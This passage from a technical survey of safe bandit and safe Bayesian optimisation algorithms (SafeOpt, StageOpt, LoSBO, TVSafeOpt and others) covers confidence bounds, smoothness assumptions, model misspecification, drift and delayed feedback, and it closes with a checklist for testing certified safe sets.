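A Gaussian process avoids choosing a particular shape. It treats the cost as a random function that tends to take similar values at similar actions, and a function called the kernel defines what counts as similar. From the data, the learner calculates an estimate m_t(x) and a standard deviation σ_t(x) for every action. The standard deviation is small near actions it has tried. SafeOpt and StageOpt, the algorithms behind the quadrotor and grip experiments described earlier, turn these into an upper bound on the cost:

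u_t(x) = m_t(x) + β_t σ_t(x).

They also assume a bound M on how much the cost can change per unit of distance between actions, known as a Lipschitz constant. An action x′ joins the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies

u_t(x) + M · distance(x, x′) ≤ τ.

For the cost x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the slope bound M = 2 is correct. Suppose the learner starts at 0.1 and accurately measures the cost there as 0.01. This is 0.24 below the limit of 0.25, so the learner can certify actions up to 0.1 + 0.24/2 = 0.22. Measuring the cost at 0.22 extends the certified set to 0.32, and further measurements extend it to 0.39 and then 0.44. The steps shrink as the cost approaches the limit, and the set never passes 0.5.

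SafeOpt tries the most uncertain action among those that might enlarge the safe set and those that might be best. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises this rule for expanding the set in every direction, including those already known to be poor. StageOpt expands the safe set first, then optimises with an ordinary UCB rule. Sui and colleagues point out that separate stages help when safety and benefit need different measurements. In a trial, for example, doctors could ask only about comfort in the first stage.

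StageOpt's guarantee has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action it tries is safe. After a finite number of rounds, it has also found every action that the expansion rule can reach with a measurement error of ε. That number increases with the number of reachable actions and roughly with 1/ε². The guarantee requires

β_t = N + R√(2(I_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where I_{t−1} is the most information that t − 1 measurements could give about the function. N is a bound on the function's norm, which is large if the function takes large values or oscillates quickly relative to the kernel. If the kernel is the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩, the model is linear again and N plays the role of S.

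The regret theory for these more flexible models is more restrictive. Hutchinson and colleagues note that work on safe Gaussian process bandits typically assumes positive slack at the optimum, whereas the linear algorithms also handle a safety limit that binds there.

### Smoothness bounds that are hard to know

A wrong M causes the same kind of error as a wrong S. With M = 0.5 instead of 2, the learner in the example would jump from 0.1 to 0.58, where the cost is 0.34. With M = 20, it would move only to 0.112 on its first step. Estimating M from data doesn't solve the problem, because the trials needed for the estimate must also be safe.

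Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore dropped M and certified as safe every action x that satisfies u_t(x) ≤ τ. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* also uses only the Gaussian process to extend the safe set. Safety then depends entirely on β_t, which in turn depends on N.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that nobody knows how to derive a numerical value of N from realistic prior knowledge. They knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid β_t. Researchers had instead fixed it at 2, 3 or 4. To test how this affects safety, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function.

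| Choice of β_t | Runs with an unsafe action, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, N = 2.5 (too low) | 1,338 |
| Valid formula, correct N | 0 |

The formula was set for a failure probability of 1 per cent, which would allow about 100 unsafe runs. The exact counts depend on the test function, but the correct N gave no failures, so the theory is plainly not wrong. But a user can't tell the second row from the third beforehand. Choosing a very large N doesn't solve this, because the safe set may then never grow.

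Their alternative, LoSBO, takes N out of the safety check. After reading a cost y at action x, it certifies x′ if

y + E + M · distance(x, x′) ≤ τ,

where E is a bound on the size of the noise. The true cost at x is at most y + E, and it can rise by at most M times the distance, so the guarantee is certain rather than probable. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified action to try, but errors in it can no longer make a trial unsafe.

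LoSBO does not average repeated readings when it checks safety. In the example with M = 2 and E = 0.1, a reading of 0.01 at x = 0.1 extends the set only to 0.17, compared with 0.22 for an accurate measurement. LoSBO did well in simulations, but there is no proof that it explores the whole reachable set. It still needs M, and the noise must be bounded, which normal noise is not.

### Convex limits on a linear response

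Some curved limits need no smoothness bound because the curve is known. For instance, a power line carries active power P and reactive power Q, and its capacity limits √(P² + Q²). If P and Q respond linearly to discounts, only the known limit is curved.

Hutchinson and colleagues call this setting linked convex constraints. An unknown matrix A maps the action x to a response Ax with n components, and the learner measures each component with noise. The response must stay in a known convex set that contains a ball of radius r around zero. The learner certifies x as safe if the set contains every response whose components all lie within β_t w_t(x) of their estimates.

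ROFUL, their algorithm that picks a direction optimistically and then scales back, carries over to this setting. It keeps at least a share

1 − (2√n / r) · β_t w_t(x_t)

of the optimistic action. With two components, r = 0.5 and an error bound of 0.05 for the action it plays, that is about 72 per cent. The share approaches 1 as the error shrinks, and the regret is still of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

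This approach would solve the x² problem if the learner could measure a linear response whose square is the cost. The limit would then require the response to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The approach does not help if the learner has to discover the curve.

### General cost functions and the eluder dimension

A more general approach assumes only that the cost function belongs to a known class. The learner keeps every function in the class that fits the data well enough and judges each action by the highest cost any of them gives. Learning is possible if measuring the cost of some actions narrows the range of possible costs for others, and the eluder dimension measures how much it does.

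Given a list of actions and a tolerance ε, a new action is ε-dependent on the list if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the list sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at the new action. Otherwise it is ε-independent, and a learner who had measured the listed actions could still mispredict its value by more than ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-independent of all earlier ones. It is K for K unrelated arms and about d for linear functions of d features.

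Pacchiano and colleagues use this measure in OPNLB, a non-linear version of OPLB. If D_r and D_c are the eluder dimensions of the reward and cost classes, its regret is of order

√(D_r T) + ((1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · √(D_c T),

up to factors that depend on the logarithm of the class sizes and lower-order terms. But OPNLB obeys only the in-expectation limit, so it may play unsafe actions as part of a lottery. Pacchiano and colleagues explain why the stricter limit is out of reach in general. Without linearity, "halfway between x₀ and x" may not be an available action or may say nothing about the cost of x, so a good action can be safe and yet impossible to test safely.

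OPNLB's constants are also discouraging. For a class of a million functions and δ = 0.01, it rules out a function only if the function's distance from the estimate exceeds about 12,600. Even if this threshold applies to the squared distance, each round adds at most 1 to it, so the learner can't rule out any function in roughly the first 12,600 rounds.

Dragazis and Pacchiano do keep to a limit in every round with non-linear costs, even when the limit applies to the realised cost. Their dosing model replaces the linear term ⟨X_t, μ⟩ with a function μ(X_t) from a known class, so the cost is non-linear only in the patient's features X_t. For a given patient, the mean cost is still proportional to the known response g(a_t), so the learner can always reduce the dose and still learn from the result. The regret is of order √(D_r T) + √(D_c T)/τ, again up to factors that depend on the class sizes.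 Their confidence sets are also much tighter. For a million functions, a noise level of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.01, the threshold on the squared distance is about 1.5.

This is the strongest per-round result described here for general cost functions, but it holds only if the class contains the true function and g has exactly the assumed shape. The experiments tested only the linear version.

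### Linear models that are slightly wrong

A linear model is often close to the truth but not exact. According to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), most research on this problem assumes that the error is at most some ε for every action. The results concern rewards. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) showed that any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems has regret proportional to T on some problems where a few arms deviate from the model.

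Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, obtained a better result by assuming instead that the model's error at each action is at most proportional to how far that action's reward falls short of the best. The model then needs to be accurate only near the optimum, and ordinary linear UCB keeps its √T regret.

This condition is hard to apply to safety. The equivalent for costs would require the model to be accurate near the limit but allow it to be wrong elsewhere. A safe learner starts well below the limit, so it would collect its first data where the model is least reliable.

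If ε is known, the learner can widen its error bounds, a remedy that *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes for rewards. For costs, the model errors in t − 1 past rounds can shift the estimate for x by at most ε√(t − 1) · w_t(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The cost of x itself can differ from the linear model by another ε. It is therefore safe to certify x if

⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + (β_t + ε√(t − 1)) · w_t(x) + ε ≤ τ.

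Unlike the β_t term, the new terms may not shrink as data accumulate. The best straight line through the origin differs from x² by up to 0.17 on the interval from 0 to 1. After many trials at x = 0.1, the check would give 0.01 + 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.35, so the learner could not certify even the action it had been playing. The allowance is useful only if ε is small compared with the limit. No published algorithm appears to do better under a per-round limit with this kind of error.

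### Parameters that drift

Least squares gives old and new data the same weight, so a learner with a longer record of safe operation reacts more slowly to a change. In the table's example of drift, the learner has 10,000 readings from before the change and goes through about 2,300 unsafe rounds before the new readings shift its estimate enough to make its choices safe again.

Drift is easy to overlook in applications. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that StageOpt assumes a static environment. In their clinical experiment, this meant assuming that the patient's response to stimulation would not improve over time, even though the therapy lasted ten weeks and aimed to restore movement.

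Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, extend SafeOpt to costs that change. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, needs a known bound Δ_t on how much any cost can change in one step. It widens each old interval by that amount in every round, combines it with the latest data, and certifies x′ only if

u_t(x) + M · distance(x, x′) + Δ_t ≤ τ

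for some x in the previous safe set. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified actions are safe at every step. The set can shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. That is acceptable for a machine with an off switch, but a patient or a power grid may need some action in every round. A guarantee of near-optimal reward applies only once the system has stopped changing.

In one simulation, the safe region moved back and forth so far that the starting point became unsafe. SafeOpt kept that point in its safe set, while TVSafeOpt removed it. In a second simulation, three gas compressors had to meet a changing demand. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's but covered 40 per cent less of the true safe region, and its regret was 74.9 per cent higher.

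The reduction was not 100 per cent, although the theorem guarantees safety with high probability. A likely reason is that the experiments appear to use a modified version that the theorem does not cover. Li and colleagues give this version, which omits M and Δ_t, because they find those quantities hard to estimate in practice.

The earlier *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) also models changes over time with a Gaussian process. Its formula for the confidence bounds contains the factor 300 log³(t/δ), which already exceeds 230,000 at t = 100 and δ = 0.01. Such large values help explain why practitioners replace these formulas with the constant 2 or 3.

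There appears to be no comparable per-round guarantee for linear bandits with drifting parameters. A simple example shows how large a safety margin one would need. Suppose the learner keeps playing x = 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the cost can change by 0.0001 per round. If the learner averages the last W readings, three standard errors come to 0.3/√W, and drift adds an error of up to about 0.00005W. The sum is smallest at a window of about 200 rounds, where it is 0.03. The learner must therefore stay about 0.03 below the limit permanently, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

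### Late or missing cost measurements

A fixed delay does not by itself make a certified set unsafe. If costs arrive 30 rounds late, the learner can use the confidence set built from the costs it has already received, which remains valid as long as μ is constant. The learner has to stay in the initial safe set for the first 30 rounds, and it learns more slowly afterwards.

Delayed feedback is dangerous if the learner records "no harm so far" as a cost of zero. If side effects take three weeks to appear and the learner raises the dose every week because it has recorded zero cost, it will have raised the dose three times by the time the first side effects appear. Delay also makes drift harder to handle, because even the newest data describe an earlier state of the system.

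If cost measurements go missing at random, the only harm is that the learner has less data. But if harmed patients are more likely to drop out, the remaining data are biased, and adding more patients doesn't remove the bias. The model of Amani and colleagues assumes the matrix B is known and needs no cost measurements, but an error in B has the same effect as a biased sensor.

### Checks before trusting a certified set

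Most of these failures leave traces that a practitioner can look for while the learner is still playing cautious actions.

1. Test the shape of the cost inside the initial safe set. In the x² example with S = 1, the initial set reaches 0.25. A line fitted at 0.1 predicts a cost of 0.025 there, but the true cost is 0.0625. With noise of 0.1, about 64 trials at 0.25 make this gap three standard errors wide, long before the 8,100 trials that would certify x = 1.
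2. Cap the distance between a new action and the nearest well-tested one, as dose-finding designs do when they move up one dose at a time. A cost that stays flat and then rises sharply would pass the first check, and a cap limits how far the learner can overshoot.
3. Double S, R and any smoothness bound, and recalculate the certified set. If the planned action drops out, its safety rests on the accuracy of those guesses, and someone should be able to justify them.
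4. Ask what the worst single outcome would be. If n independent trials show no serious harm, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 trials that is 3 per cent, which is too much if the harm is grave.
5. Return to a reference action at regular intervals. With noise of 0.1, 36 fresh readings are enough to detect a shift of 0.05 from a well-known mean at three standard errors. If the reference cost has moved, discard the old data or widen the error bounds.
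6. Count every missing cost as harmful and see whether the action still passes. In the drop-out example, this raises the estimate from 18 to 30 per cent, which is the true rate.
7. Run the complete algorithm, with the settings intended for real use, on simulated costs that bend, jump or drift, and count the runs with a violation. Fiedler and colleagues' simulations exposed the fixed value β_t = 2 in this way without putting anyone at risk.
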